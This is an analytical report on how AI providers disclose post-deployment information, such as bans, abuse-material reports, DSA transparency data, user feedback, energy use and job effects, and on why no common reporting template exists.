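| Period | Banned accounts | Appeals | Bans overturned | Overturned bans as a share of appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
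| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

Bans rose almost eightfold in the first half of 2026. Anthropic may have had more users, more misuse, stricter rules or better detection, but it doesn't break the total down by reason. In August 2025, its description of what can lead to a ban mentioned only violations of the Usage Policy. By January 2026, it also mentioned the consumer and commercial terms and the policy on supported regions. The later totals may therefore include people banned only for opening an account in a country where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude.

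The higher share of successful appeals suggests that Anthropic made more mistakes, although it may also have changed how it handles appeals. About 3.5% of banned users appealed in the latest period. If all the bans that users didn't appeal were correct, about 0.4% of bans were mistaken. If those bans were mistaken as often as the appealed ones, Anthropic mistakenly banned about 1.2 million accounts.

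OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page has no total for banned accounts to compare with these, but it does have figures on child safety, which Anthropic also publishes.

### Reports of child sexual abuse material

AI companies report child sexual abuse material to the CyberTipline, run by the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which passes reports to law enforcement. OpenAI submitted 75,027 reports in the first half of 2025 and 126,597 in the first half of 2026, a rise of 69%. OpenAI says several reports may concern the same user or image and the total includes follow-up reports, so these figures are not counts of offenders.

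Anthropic reported 613 pieces of content in the first half of 2025 and 5,005 in the second. For the first half of 2026 it published the number of reports instead, which was 15,079. Its detection methods had also changed. In early 2025 it used only hash matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal images. It later added classifiers, which can find previously unrecorded images.

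Anthropic's latest figures are more useful because they are divided by type. Hash matching produced 12,614 reports and the classifier for new material produced 2,018. Another 193 concerned other offences, such as grooming, which leaves 254 outside the listed categories. Most of the growth since early 2025 therefore seems to have come from hash matching, which Anthropic was already using, rather than from the new classifiers.

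All these companies use NCMEC's standard form, but its figures on AI have still been badly misunderstood. According to NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)*, AI-related reports rose from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. The form had a single "Generative AI" checkbox. Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* explains that companies ticked it whether they had found an AI-generated image, a text prompt requesting one, or a known image that a user had uploaded or that was in a model's training data.

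In the first half of 2025, Amazon submitted 380,000 of the 485,000 reports with this box ticked. Press coverage treated the total as a surge in AI-generated abuse images, and a US Senate press release repeated the claim. Amazon later told Bloomberg that none of its reports concerned AI-generated material. It had scanned its training data for known images, using a threshold so broad that many matches were false.

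Pfefferkorn criticises both NCMEC, which knew that companies used the box inconsistently, and Amazon, which supplied almost no details. Amazon's defence, in Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*, is that it warned NCMEC in 2024 that it would lack the information to make its reports actionable. NCMEC told Pfefferkorn that it was working on more detailed reporting options, but that the results would still depend on what companies chose to enter.

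NCMEC's figures support that last point. Since October 2023, companies have been able to mark images and videos as AI-generated. By the end of 2025 they had marked just over 11,000, while NCMEC's staff had identified more than 158,000. NCMEC has since sorted the 2025 reports in more detail. Of these reports, 1.1 million came from Amazon's AI services, and only about 7,000, or 0.5% of the total, concerned users generating or possessing AI-generated abuse material. Another 133,000 did not contain enough information to show how anyone had used AI.

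### Why the prevalence of misuse is unknown

The prevalence of misuse is its share of all use. Threat reports cannot be used to measure it because companies choose which cases to include. Counts of bans and reports are more complete, but they cover only what a company detected and usually come without a matching total for all accounts or conversations. The Partnership on AI found in 2026 that providers reported child sexual abuse material, but that the prevalence of other misuse remained unknown. Even the figures published on child sexual abuse material are counts rather than rates.

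A random sample of conversations, like the one Anthropic used for election-related requests, could show how often common kinds of misuse occur. But if one conversation in a million involved planning a serious cyberattack, a sample of 250,000 would probably contain none. A template could therefore combine estimates for common misuse with coded case studies of rare, severe misuse.

The EU already has standard templates for some enforcement figures. The Digital Services Act, its law on online services such as social media and search engines, requires companies to report on content moderation. Companies published their first reports in a shared, machine-readable format in early 2026, according to CADE's *First harmonised DSA transparency reports standardise platform content moderation data*. OpenAI and Anthropic both completed the templates.

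The form covers government orders, complaints about content, and moderation that companies begin themselves, which they break down by type of violation, detection method and penalty. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains that the company left a field blank if it did not apply and entered zero if nothing happened, which avoids a common confusion between the two.

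But the form is designed for platforms where people publish content, and it suits chatbots poorly. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers only the parts of Claude.ai that fall under the law, from May to December 2025. Anthropic calls the format "not always suitable" for such a service. OpenAI's report covers five services for the whole year. OpenAI also recorded warnings to users as suspensions, so a reader could easily overestimate how many people lost access.

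Some of OpenAI's response times could also be misleading. For a broad category, OpenAI takes the median of the subcategories' medians, regardless of how many complaints each subcategory received. Suppose one subcategory had 1,000 complaints with a median of two hours, and another had ten with a median of 100 hours. The category's published median would be 51 hours, even though OpenAI had dealt with about half of all complaints within two hours.

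OpenAI will soon have to report on ChatGPT more often. The European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine in August 2026, based on 159 million monthly users in the EU, according to The Next Web's *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*. Services in this group report twice a year. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the group's rules, according to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*. The EU user count also provides a rough denominator for calculating rates, which Anthropic's worldwide count of bans lacks.

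### User feedback

Pratt and Tanjaya found in 2025 that providers commonly had email addresses, forms or community portals for user feedback, but rarely published summaries of what they received. Providers also disclosed little about how they followed up or offered redress. Few offered users any incentive to send feedback other than bug bounties. In 2026 the Partnership found that providers still prioritized feedback on security risks over feedback on broader safety concerns.

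In a small test, researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, posed as a 13-year-old Irish girl and asked ChatGPT about self-harm, suicide and eating disorders. They then reported 20 harmful answers through OpenAI's form for EU users. CCDH's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports* found that OpenAI replied to only one report within two weeks and did not say which report it was answering.

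The researchers used one account and sent all the reports on one day in September 2025. OpenAI may also have acted on some of them without replying, but a real girl would have had no way to tell. If a template's only field on feedback were whether a company accepts it, OpenAI could answer yes because it has a form, without disclosing the unanswered reports.

Complaints about harmful content are the type of feedback most ready for a template. A provider could publish how many complaints it received on each subject, how many it reviewed and upheld, how long it took to reply, and what it changed. The EU form already has some of these fields. The form also shows why companies need to record both the user's complaint and the reviewer's conclusion. OpenAI sorts complaints by the violation the user alleged, although its reviewers may have found a different violation or none.

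General feedback is harder to standardise. A thumbs-down might mean that an answer was dangerous, wrong or too long, and the conversation may be private. Providers could report the number of ratings and summarise the main reasons for them, but comparing rates between providers would reveal little unless their apps asked for feedback in similar ways. An app that asks for a rating after every answer will collect more complaints than one that puts the rating button in a menu.

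### Energy, carbon and water

Providers can measure environmental impact more directly than misuse, because data centres have meters for electricity and water, but deciding what to count is difficult. The Partnership found in 2026 that providers report environmental impacts in different ways, and called standards "crucial". In 2025, for example, Google published energy, carbon and water figures for the median Gemini prompt, while Mistral published a life-cycle analysis with figures per response, which is a different quantity. The invented figures below show how much such choices can matter.

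Suppose the chips running a model use 0.10 watt-hours (Wh) of electricity to answer a typical prompt. The rest of the computer and the spare machines that the company keeps ready for busy periods add 0.06 Wh. Cooling and power losses add 25% to the total:

(0.10 + 0.06) × 1.25 = 0.20 Wh

A provider that counts only the energy used by the chips would report half as much for the same prompt as one that counts the whole data centre.

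A life-cycle analysis can also include training and hardware manufacturing. If training used 50 gigawatt-hours and the model answered 500 billion prompts before the provider retired it, training would add 0.10 Wh to each prompt, or 0.50 Wh if the model answered only 100 billion. Nobody knows the final number of prompts while a model is still in use, so a template should list training energy separately from the per-prompt figure.

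The median energy use per prompt describes an ordinary request well, but calculating total consumption requires the mean. If 99 prompts use 0.20 Wh each and one long coding task uses 50 Wh, the median is 0.20 Wh and the mean is about 0.70 Wh. Multiplying the median by the number of prompts would give a total of 20 Wh, when the actual total is about 70 Wh.

Carbon figures depend on how a company accounts for its electricity. The location-based method uses the emissions of the local grid. If the grid emits 400 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, using 0.20 Wh produces 0.08 grams. The market-based method also accounts for the electricity a company has contracted to buy. If clean power contracts covered 75% of its consumption, the company could report 0.02 grams. Both methods are legitimate, but comparing one company's location-based figure with another's market-based figure would be meaningless.

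Water figures can also differ in what they cover. One company might count only the water that evaporates while cooling its data centres, while another might include the water that power stations use to generate its electricity. A data centre can sometimes save water on site by using a cooling system that needs more electricity, so a figure that counts only on-site water could make the change look better than it was.

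These fields would make the figures much easier to compare:

| Field | What the provider would report |
|---|---|
| Boundary | Whether the figures cover chips, whole computers or the data centre, including cooling and spare machines |
| Training and hardware | Separate totals for each |
| Task | Text, images, video or long agent tasks, with their typical length |
| Average | Both the mean and the median, with the number of requests |
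| Carbon | Both location-based and market-based emissions |
| Water | Evaporation on site, and water used to generate electricity |
| Total | Annual consumption for the whole service, by region |

The annual total is important because a service can become more efficient and still use more energy. If energy per prompt halves while the number of prompts triples, total energy use rises by 50%.

Providers could not complete all these fields alone. A company that rents its servers needs figures from the cloud host, and the host needs a rule for dividing the energy and water used for cooling and other shared purposes among its customers. The provider of an open model can report the energy used in training, but it can't measure the energy used by everyone who runs the model. Energy and water figures are still closer to being ready for a template than figures on the prevalence of misuse. For energy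 and water, companies mainly need to agree on what to include and how to measure it, whereas they still lack a reliable way to find many cases of misuse.

### Jobs

Partnership on AI (2025) analysed company disclosures about AI and found that fewer than half covered AI's effects on the workforce. But it is unclear how much AI providers could usefully report about jobs, because they cannot attribute changes in employment to their own models.

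Suppose a translation agency lays off ten people. Its staff use models from three companies, it recently lost a large customer, and some of its clients now translate documents themselves with a chatbot. Even the agency's manager may not know how many of the jobs would have survived without AI, let alone without one particular model. A model provider knows much less. Its data may show many translation requests, as Anthropic's Economic Index can, but not whether a request replaced a translator, helped one work faster or produced a translation that nobody would have paid for.

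One view is that only outside researchers can measure these effects. They can use employment records and surveys, and are less likely than a provider to have a commercial interest in the answer. Pratt and Tanjaya found that academics, civil society and watchdog organisations led much of the research on labour and environmental impacts. They also note that different impacts need different timelines. A drop in hiring, for example, might not become clear until years after a quarterly report was due.

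Outside researchers need providers' data to estimate AI's effect on jobs. Suppose that employment of translators fell by 6% in regions where people used AI heavily for translation and by 2% where they used it little. The difference of four percentage points would be an estimate of AI's effect if employment would otherwise have changed by the same amount in both groups. To make this comparison, researchers would need to know how much people in each region used AI for translation and when they started, which employment records alone don't show.

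Providers could supply usage figures by task, region and month in a form that researchers can combine. Figures from only one provider could be misleading, since a region where few people use Claude may have many ChatGPT users. Even with data from every provider, researchers could normally estimate only how AI in general affects jobs, so a template field for "jobs lost because of this model" would produce guesses.

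Providers know much more about the workers who help make their models, such as those who label training data or review disturbing content. The Partnership found in 2026 that providers had warned about risks to entry-level workers and about changing skill requirements, but had not published research on risks related to worker abuse and labour sourcing. A template could have fields for the number of data workers, the countries they work in, their pay, the contractors that employ them, and how often they view distressing material. Providers may have to collect some of this information from contractors, but they can make disclosure a condition of the work.

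## Why no common template exists

By December 2026, common forms existed for a few kinds of post-deployment information, such as serious incidents in the EU, but not for usage, the prevalence of misuse, general user feedback or effects on jobs. The reasons people usually give for this gap are also reasons why AI companies disclose so little, so the two problems are easy to confuse. They are separate, because Anthropic publishes detailed usage figures without a common template, and companies can ignore existing templates.

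### The 2024 review and its follow-up

In November 2024, Pratt and Tanjaya reviewed 12 providers. Seven had open models (the Allen Institute for AI, BigCode, IBM, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and Stability AI) and five had restricted-access models (Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Inflection and OpenAI). Pratt and Tanjaya divided their four practices into 18 processes and looked for public evidence that each provider carried them out. They also asked the providers to check and add to the findings, then rated each process by how many providers had adopted it.

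| Rating | Providers that had adopted the process | Processes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 3: tools for sharing activity logs with trusted outsiders, tracking of watermarks or identifiers, systematic reporting of incidents to a third party |
| Low | 1 to 3, or partial adoption only | 8: usage statistics, information on downstream applications, labour indicators, environmental indicators, synthetic content indicators, summaries of incidents and violations, follow-up on feedback, incentives to give feedback |
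| Medium | 4 to 6 | 4: monitoring for incidents, monitoring for policy violations, access for outside researchers, summaries of user feedback |
| High | 7 to 12 | 2: explaining how to give feedback, committing resources to research on societal effects |
| Not rated | – | 1: surveys of how people use models, where providers may not play a key role |

The two processes rated high are among the least revealing. A provider can set aside money for research and explain how to send feedback without publishing anything about how people use its models or what goes wrong.

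These ratings are rough. A process would get a high rating whether seven providers or all 12 had adopted it. Pratt and Tanjaya did not score quality, so a provider with a careful system for detecting violations counted the same as one whose software missed most of them. Inflection, Mistral, OpenAI and Stability AI did not respond, so for a third of the sample the review relied on public information alone and could have missed monitoring that those companies did privately. This matters less for processes that consist of publishing something, because published figures are of little use to the public if nobody can find them.

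The Partnership on AI repeated the exercise in April 2026 with 13 providers and 19 processes. According to the provider list in Smith's article, the new sample left out BigCode and Inflection and added Alibaba, Amazon and DeepSeek.

Partnership on AI rated progress since 2025 separately for the leading providers and the rest of the field. It rated the rest's progress as moderate on societal impact research and user feedback, and limited on incidents and policy violations. For usage information, its web page rates the rest's progress as "limited" in one table and "moderate" in another. Both ratings are below the leaders' "significant", so the finding that most providers trail a few leaders on usage holds either way. Because these ratings measure progress and the 2024 ratings measured adoption, they do not show whether any provider has since adopted the three processes that none had adopted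 in 2024.

### A fall in transparency scores

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* covers 13 companies. Researchers from Stanford, Princeton and other universities scored each company on 100 indicators, such as whether it discloses its model's usage by region, and gave one point for each adequate disclosure. Seven companies wrote their own reports. The researchers compiled the other six from public information, with help from an AI agent. Two researchers scored every indicator independently and agreed 89.4% of the time. The companies could then dispute their scores.

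On average, companies met 25% of the indicators on usage data, 29% of those on impact and 43% of those on post-deployment monitoring. They met 69% of the indicators on acceptable use policies, so they were much more likely to publish the rules for using a model than what people did with it. Six companies, including Google and Meta, scored zero on usage data. OpenAI scored 20%, but it launched its Signals series after the scoring ended, so it might score higher in a new edition.

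The average total score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40.69 in 2025. The companies, the indicators and the way of collecting information all changed between the two years, so the difference is not a reliable measure of how much disclosure changed.

Most of the fall came from companies joining and leaving the index. The nine companies in both editions lost between 47 and 55 points in total, or about five to six points each on average. IBM gained 31 points and Writer gained 16, while Amazon lost 2, Anthropic 5, Google 6, OpenAI 14, Meta 29 and Mistral 37. AI21 Labs lost fewer than ten, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a summary of the results. The four newcomers, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, averaged only 21.5.

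Even this smaller fall is hard to interpret. Only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same. The researchers wrote 55 new ones and produced the other 36 by changing, splitting or merging old ones, and they made several stricter. For example, a company could once earn a point with a vague description of what its model can do. It now has to list the capabilities it specifically optimised for in the later stages of training, so it could lose that point while still publishing everything it had published before.

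Reports compiled by the researchers scored around half as much as those written by companies, and Mistral and Anthropic wrote their own in 2024 but not in 2025. This may explain part of Mistral's steep fall in score, although companies that decline to write a report may also be less open in general.

Some companies withdrew information. AI21 Labs stopped disclosing the size of its training data, and OpenAI stopped naming the company that supplied its computing power. OpenAI also became less open about how it enforced its usage policies after deployment. Its system card for GPT-4 described how reviewers and software detected violations, and how the company warned, suspended or banned users. The card for o3, a later model, contained much less on enforcement.

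The decline is therefore partly real, but the scores cannot show how large it is. They also cannot show whether post-deployment disclosure rose or fell, because nearly all the indicators on usage, impact and monitoring were new.

### Five premises

Pratt and Tanjaya identified five challenges: a lack of norms, barriers to sharing data, misaligned incentives, limited infrastructure and the decentralised use of open models. They presented these as obstacles to documenting and disclosing information. The same challenges can be rearranged into an argument about why there is no common template:

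1. Organisations do not agree on definitions.
2. Nobody has agreed who should file the reports.
3. The responsible organisation often lacks the data, above all for open models.
4. Disclosure carries commercial and legal risks.
5. No institution stands ready to receive the reports and use them.

All five premises are at least partly true, but a premise can be true without explaining why no common template exists. The test is whether the problem would stop a competent body from writing a form that several organisations could fill in. A shortage of data, for instance, leaves fields blank but doesn't prevent anyone from writing the form.

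By this test, the main reason there is no common template is the lack of an institution that receives reports and has the authority to demand them. Disagreements over definitions and filing help explain why the existing forms have not merged into one. Missing data and commercial risk mainly explain why little is disclosed.

Much of the evidence on these obstacles comes from NIST. Rao and colleagues reviewed 87 papers and held three workshops in April and May 2025, attended by 33 federal staff, 26 outside experts and 157 members of a larger NIST consortium. Two reviewers sorted participants' comments and passages from the papers by theme, and found obstacles much like those the Partnership found.

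The sources overlap, which weakens this confirmation. Pratt and Tanjaya's report was one of the five papers the NIST team started its search from, and Kevin Klyman worked on both the NIST report and the Transparency Index. The workshops show that practitioners recognise these obstacles, but not how often each one prevents disclosure. Many of the comments also concern monitoring, which a company has to do before it has anything to disclose.

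### Unsettled definitions

Participants in the NIST workshops said it was often unclear what to monitor and how. One complained that metrics followed a different logic for each use of a system, which made it hard to build shared monitoring tools. The literature that Rao and colleagues reviewed includes similar complaints about incident databases, each of which has its own criteria. The problem extends beyond post-deployment information. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, the standardised data needed to track fairness, privacy and explainability over time does not exist.

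A form with a single box for emissions could receive very different numbers for the same model, depending on how emissions are defined. Meta estimated that training Llama 4 produced 1,999 tons of greenhouse gases by the location-based method and zero by the market-based method. The market-based figure is zero because Meta matches all its electricity use with clean and renewable energy.

Companies sometimes cite the lack of standards as a reason for withholding information. Google gave the absence of industry-standard methods as a reason for not disclosing some environmental information to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*. But it published its environmental figures for the median Gemini prompt that same year, although the industry still had no agreed method.

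Organizations can write a form without an agreed standard. The European Commission issued its template for serious incidents while experts still disagreed about whether an AI incident had to involve actual harm. It could do so because the AI Act had already defined a serious incident for legal purposes. The ambiguous AI checkbox on the US form for reporting child sexual abuse material produced misleading totals, but companies still used the form. Poor definitions therefore explain bad data better than they explain a missing form.

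Companies can also come to agree on a format after they are given a template. In 2025, the Transparency Index gave companies an example answer for each indicator for the first time. The companies' answers became more alike without their having to negotiate a common format first, and almost all of IBM's answers followed the format of the examples.

The difficulty also depends on the type of information. Pratt and Tanjaya thought that tracking watermarks and measuring the effects of synthetic content might need more research before anyone could standardise them, but that there was already research to build on for usage statistics and incident reports. Unsettled definitions are therefore a good reason for lacking a template on synthetic content, but not for lacking one on the number of users.

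Differing definitions help explain why there is no common template across countries. Pratt and Tanjaya point out that regulatory definitions and expectations about transparency vary between jurisdictions and sometimes conflict. Each government can settle a definition for its own form, but a provider may then have to report the same event differently to two authorities.

### Who files and who has the data

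Pratt and Tanjaya describe "finger-pointing". Without agreed responsibilities, each organisation can argue that another should do the reporting. Participants in the NIST workshops asked who should monitor a system and who should fix a problem after an incident. One participant did not know where to report a model's behaviour, as opposed to an ordinary security vulnerability.

The fields on a disclosure form depend on who will fill them in. A cloud host can report how many requests a model received, while a hospital can report whether its doctors followed the model's advice. A single form for both would leave each with many questions it could not answer.

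There is little room for dispute over who should report on products such as ChatGPT, Claude.ai and the Gemini app, because one company both develops the model and runs the application. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could share a template for these products without deciding who should report on models inside other companies' software. Disagreement over who should file explains why no template covers the whole value chain, but not why these companies lack a common one for their own chat products. A law can also settle who must report, as the AI Act does by making the provider of a general-purpose model responsible for reporting serious incidents.

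Lack of data is a harder problem to solve. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports that IBM and Writer, which sell mainly to businesses, said they lacked key information from deployers about how much people used their models and for what. Rao and colleagues add that employers may not know which AI services their staff use on personal accounts. Logs from a system spread across many servers can also be hard to combine. Providers of open models may have no usage data at all.

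The scores for each company allow a rough test of how much missing data matters. If it were the main reason for low disclosure, companies with open flagship models should disclose far less about usage than companies that control access to theirs. The five companies with open models met 20% of the usage indicators on average, and the eight with closed models met 27.5%, a small difference given only five indicators and 13 companies. Google, Mistral and xAI had closed models and scored zero, although each runs its own chatbot and can count its users. Writer and IBM had the two highest scores, despite the gaps in their data.

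A company can earn a point by stating that it doesn't have some information and naming the organisation that does, so a high score may partly reflect openness about what the company doesn't know. This rule would also work well in a template. If a provider entered "held by the cloud host" in the field for total requests, a regulator would know whom to ask.

Some use of open models will always be impossible to report. This limits what any template can achieve, but it doesn't justify having no template for the use that can be reported.

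### Commercial and legal risk

Companies have reasons to keep post-deployment information to themselves. Usage figures can help competitors, and a record of failures can attract legal scrutiny. Participants in the NIST workshops said there was little incentive to report incidents and that much of the relevant information was proprietary. They also said that customers may not want to pay for monitoring features, and one participant said that months could pass before an organisation approved even a simple field study.

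Companies' answers to the 2025 Transparency Index show how common commercial reasons for withholding information are. For 27 of the 100 indicators, Anthropic wrote that the information was proprietary and that it was protecting its competitive advantages and intellectual property. Amazon acknowledged that it did not publicly disclose information for 33 indicators, and Google acknowledged the same for 30. These totals include indicators on training and evaluation as well as use after release.

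Google's answer about training compute shows that a company may withhold a figure even when a shared method for measuring it exists. Google endorses a method from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group it helped found, but doesn't publish the result. It thinks competitors could combine the number with other details to work out its approach, and that the same details could help attackers. Companies could easily withhold counts of users or banned accounts too, even with a shared method for counting them.

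Commercial and legal risk probably doesn't prevent a template either, because one exists for training data, which companies are especially reluctant to disclose, partly because several developers face copyright lawsuits. Companies met only 15% of the indicators on the properties of their training data, the lowest score of any major topic. Yet the AI Act requires providers to publish a summary of their training data, and the AI Office wrote a template for that summary.

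The risks do not seem to affect all companies equally. IBM scored 95 out of 100, while Midjourney and xAI scored 14. The four companies that sell mainly to other businesses averaged 68, compared with about 29 for the other nine. The researchers suggest that business customers want more information before they buy because they take on some of a model's risks when they build products on it. This gives companies that sell to them a commercial reason to disclose. But Amazon also sells mainly to businesses and scored only 39, so the type of customer cannot fully explain the differences.

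Reluctance to disclose may still affect templates indirectly. A company that wants to keep its figures private has little reason to spend time agreeing on how to present them. This could explain why providers have not written a common template, but not why governments, universities or standards bodies haven't.

### An institution to receive the reports

Pratt and Tanjaya found no agreed organisation, process or database for analysing post-deployment information about foundation models. They contrast this with road safety in the United States, where the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration collects a sample of crashes reported by the police and uses it to weigh the costs and benefits of safety rules. In the UK, Cifas manages a large database of fraud cases. A person who fills in a form for either system knows roughly what will happen to the information.

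Forms exist largely where somebody has a mandate to receive or require reports, as would be expected if the absence of such an institution explains the missing template.

| Information | Required recipient or audience | State of the definitions | Common form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious incidents involving the most capable models in the EU | AI Office | Experts disagree, but the law has its own definition | Yes |
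| Child sexual abuse material in the US | National Center for Missing & Exploited Children | Companies interpreted the AI checkbox differently | Yes |
| Content moderation in the EU | The public | Some categories suit chatbots poorly | Yes |
| Overall usage of AI models | None | Units differ, but simple counts are possible | No |
| General user feedback | None | Ratings have several possible meanings | No |
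| Effects on jobs | None | Researchers cannot attribute job losses to one model | No |

For the three kinds of information with common forms, a law specified who should report and to whom. Their definitions were not unusually clear, and the companies were not especially willing to report. This pattern is only suggestive, because there are just six cases and the same law often creates both the recipient and the form. It is more accurate to say that a government decision tends to produce both than that having a recipient automatically leads to a form.

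Recipients of voluntary reports have had much less effect. The AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor were already collecting incidents when Pratt and Tanjaya wrote their report, but neither had the backing of both industry and government. Partnership on AI has since created the Global AI Progress Hub and invited organisations to use it to document their actions, progress and the effects of their efforts. The hub could become a place to send reports, but nobody has to use it, and describing a company's good practices is different from counting its incidents.

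The Transparency Index already has many features of a common template. It has definitions, an owner, numbered indicators and example answers, and several companies have completed it. Some indicators specify a unit, such as monthly active users for each of a company's five main products. Others are looser. One requires only that a company disclose statistics on how it enforces its acceptable use policy, so two companies might both earn the point with figures that can't be compared.

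Participation fell even though the researchers were ready to receive and analyse the reports and publish the results. According to Stanford CRFM, 74% of the companies contacted in 2024 agreed to submit a report, compared with 30% of those contacted in 2025. One company that declined said its staff were too busy. Another did not consider itself an AI developer, and a third said that such transparency was inappropriate for companies that serve businesses, although three such companies had the highest scores.

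An institution therefore needs a legal power, a contract or enough influence to make companies respond, in addition to a form and a willingness to read the answers. Pratt and Tanjaya recommended that governments commit resources to post-deployment monitoring by September 2025, draft plans for monitoring incidents by March 2026 and extend the work to usage of the most capable or riskiest models by March 2027. The EU has made the most progress on incidents, but it has no equivalent system for usage.

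### Different readers and fast-changing products

Other explanations do not depend on any of the five premises. One is that a common template would be a bad idea because readers need different things, which IBM's researchers concluded from their work on FactSheets. Workshop participants told Rao and colleagues something similar, and the researchers list as a separate barrier that monitoring depends on how a system is used. A hospital and a bank, for example, need to watch for different failures.

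The differences between readers are a good argument against a single document for everyone, but if they were the main obstacle, there should be several well-established templates by now, one for each type of reader. The EU has followed this approach for incidents, with one form for general-purpose models and a draft form for high-risk systems. There is no common form for disclosing usage to any audience.

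Another explanation is that AI products change too quickly for forms to keep up. One paper that Rao and colleagues cite warns that standards written today are unlikely to be sufficient in a year. Participants also said it was difficult to monitor features that suppliers add to software their organisations already use. To keep up with changes, the Transparency Index's researchers replaced or revised 91 of their 100 indicators after two editions, so nobody can say exactly how much transparency fell.

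The pace of change in AI is a serious problem for some fields in a template. A count of conversations was a reasonable measure of use when people mostly chatted with AI models, but it is a poor one for an agent that works for hours after a single prompt. Other fields, such as the date of an incident, the harm it caused and the number of people with an account, will mean much the same next year. A template could keep these fields fixed and revise the others in numbered versions, as MITRE does with its catalogue of attack techniques. The pace of change makes a template harder to maintain and may discourage organisations from taking it on, but it doesn't make a common template impossible.

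### A political choice

The remaining explanation is that governments could have required a template and chose not to. Pratt and Tanjaya observe that policymakers may see lighter documentation duties as a way to promote innovation. Some recent decisions fit this view. The EU dropped its planned template for companies' post-market monitoring, and California's law requires only four basic items in an incident report. The AI Act requires little *public* disclosure from model providers beyond the summary of training data.

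This explanation overlaps with the lack of a receiving institution, because governments are best able to create one with real authority. It also accounts for the cases that count against the other premises. Where legislators wanted information badly enough, they obtained a form despite disputed definitions, incomplete data and reluctant companies. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* reaches a compatible conclusion about disclosure. It does not expect market forces to improve transparency on many of the topics where it is poor, and it says governments should consider whether to intervene.

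Many governments may never have considered a usage template, let alone chosen to go without one, and ChatGPT had been available for little more than two years when Pratt and Tanjaya described the gap. A government might also have good reasons to wait, since a badly designed form can do more damage if it is mandatory than if it is voluntary.

If a government required a template, it would also work better for some information than for others. For chat products that providers run themselves, the companies have the data and researchers know how to count users, so the main thing missing is a body that can require a common format. For open models, a government would first have to decide which hosts and deployers should report, and some use still could not be tracked. For effects on jobs, a template could collect usage figures but not job losses, because providers cannot attribute those to their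 own models.

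## How early documentation shapes later templates

Pratt and Tanjaya expected that voluntary reports published before any standard exists would help shape what later templates require. They did not test this prediction. They thought early documents would help even if their format and content varied, because organisations could compare them and work out which needs they shared.

Early documentation could shape later templates in at least four ways. An early report can show that a figure is feasible to produce. Once one company has published its users by country, others find it harder to argue that nobody can count them. A report can also supply vocabulary, such as a list of topics or violations that later drafters keep. It can create expectations among readers, who notice when a company omits something its competitors publish. Finally, it can give drafters text to copy, from field names to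 whole definitions. Anthropic's Economic Index, for instance, shows that a provider can report use by occupational task and supplies categories for it, but OpenAI's data dictionary is a better source of text to copy.

A template can come after an earlier document and resemble it without having been influenced by it. Both may have a field for the date of an incident, for example, because any sensible drafter would include one. Better evidence of influence would be a drafter's own account of the sources, or an unusual feature that reappears in the template, such as an odd threshold or a mistake. A change to a draft soon after an early report came out would also be evidence, especially if somebody had sent that report to the drafters. With enough cases, researchers could check whether fields that companies had already published were more likely to enter templates than similar fields that nobody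 had published.

### Datasheets and model cards

Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets for datasets in 2018, and Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards soon afterwards. Both consist of questions for developers to answer, many of them open-ended.

Organisations have adopted the name and headings from the original proposal more widely than its definitions. Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024) found in *Foundation Model Transparency Reports* that organisations vary considerably in which of the original questions they answer. Meta's model card for Llama 2 has most of the main headings but does not address several of the detailed questions.

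Many other proposals followed. Of the 37 frameworks that Winecoff and Bogen reviewed, only eight came with any evidence about how they worked in practice, so anyone who borrowed from the rest borrowed an untested design. In a few cases the borrowing is well documented, as with the GovAI FactSheet and IBM's FactSheets.

The influence of model cards on government requirements is harder to trace. Bommasani and colleagues compared a list of 100 transparency indicators with six policies, including the EU's AI Act, a US executive order and voluntary codes from Canada and the G7. Five of the six policies call for a description of a model's limitations, four for a description of its capabilities, and three for central documentation of the model. Model cards came first and typically cover these subjects, but regulators would probably have thought of limitations and capabilities without them.

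The policies also contain little that drafters could have copied from a model card. Bommasani and colleagues found that the policies rarely specify how precise a number must be or how a company should report an evaluation. Model cards most plausibly influenced the policies by shaping expectations. By 2023, people in the field took for granted that developers would publish some kind of document with a new model, and a government could build on that habit without adopting the fields of any existing template. Pratt and Tanjaya point out that no post-deployment document is as well established as the model card.

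Some resemblances between templates are only weak evidence of influence. "Ecosystem cards", proposed in 2023, have separate versions for datasets, models and applications, and the TechOps templates of 2025 make almost the same division. The TechOps researchers may have followed the earlier scheme, but the division also matches how developers build AI products.

### From voluntary platform reports to the Digital Services Act

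Transparency reports in social media have a longer history. In 2010, Google reported receiving more than 1,200 government requests from 36 jurisdictions to remove content or hand over information. LinkedIn, Microsoft and Twitter soon followed, and many more companies joined after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of US government surveillance in 2013. According to figures from the campaign group Access Now, cited by Bommasani and colleagues, six companies published transparency reports in 2012 and more than 60 did in 2015. Etsy, an online marketplace, extended the practice in 2015 by reporting how it dealt with users who broke its rules.

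Outside groups influenced what these reports contained. The Electronic Frontier Foundation scored companies on their practices, and high scorers such as Apple publicised the results. Twitter reorganised its reporting to follow a toolkit from the think tank New America and Harvard's Berkman Klein Center. Campaigners and academics also wrote the Santa Clara Principles, which the Montreal AI Ethics Institute (2020) summarised as focusing on numbers, notice and appeals in content moderation.

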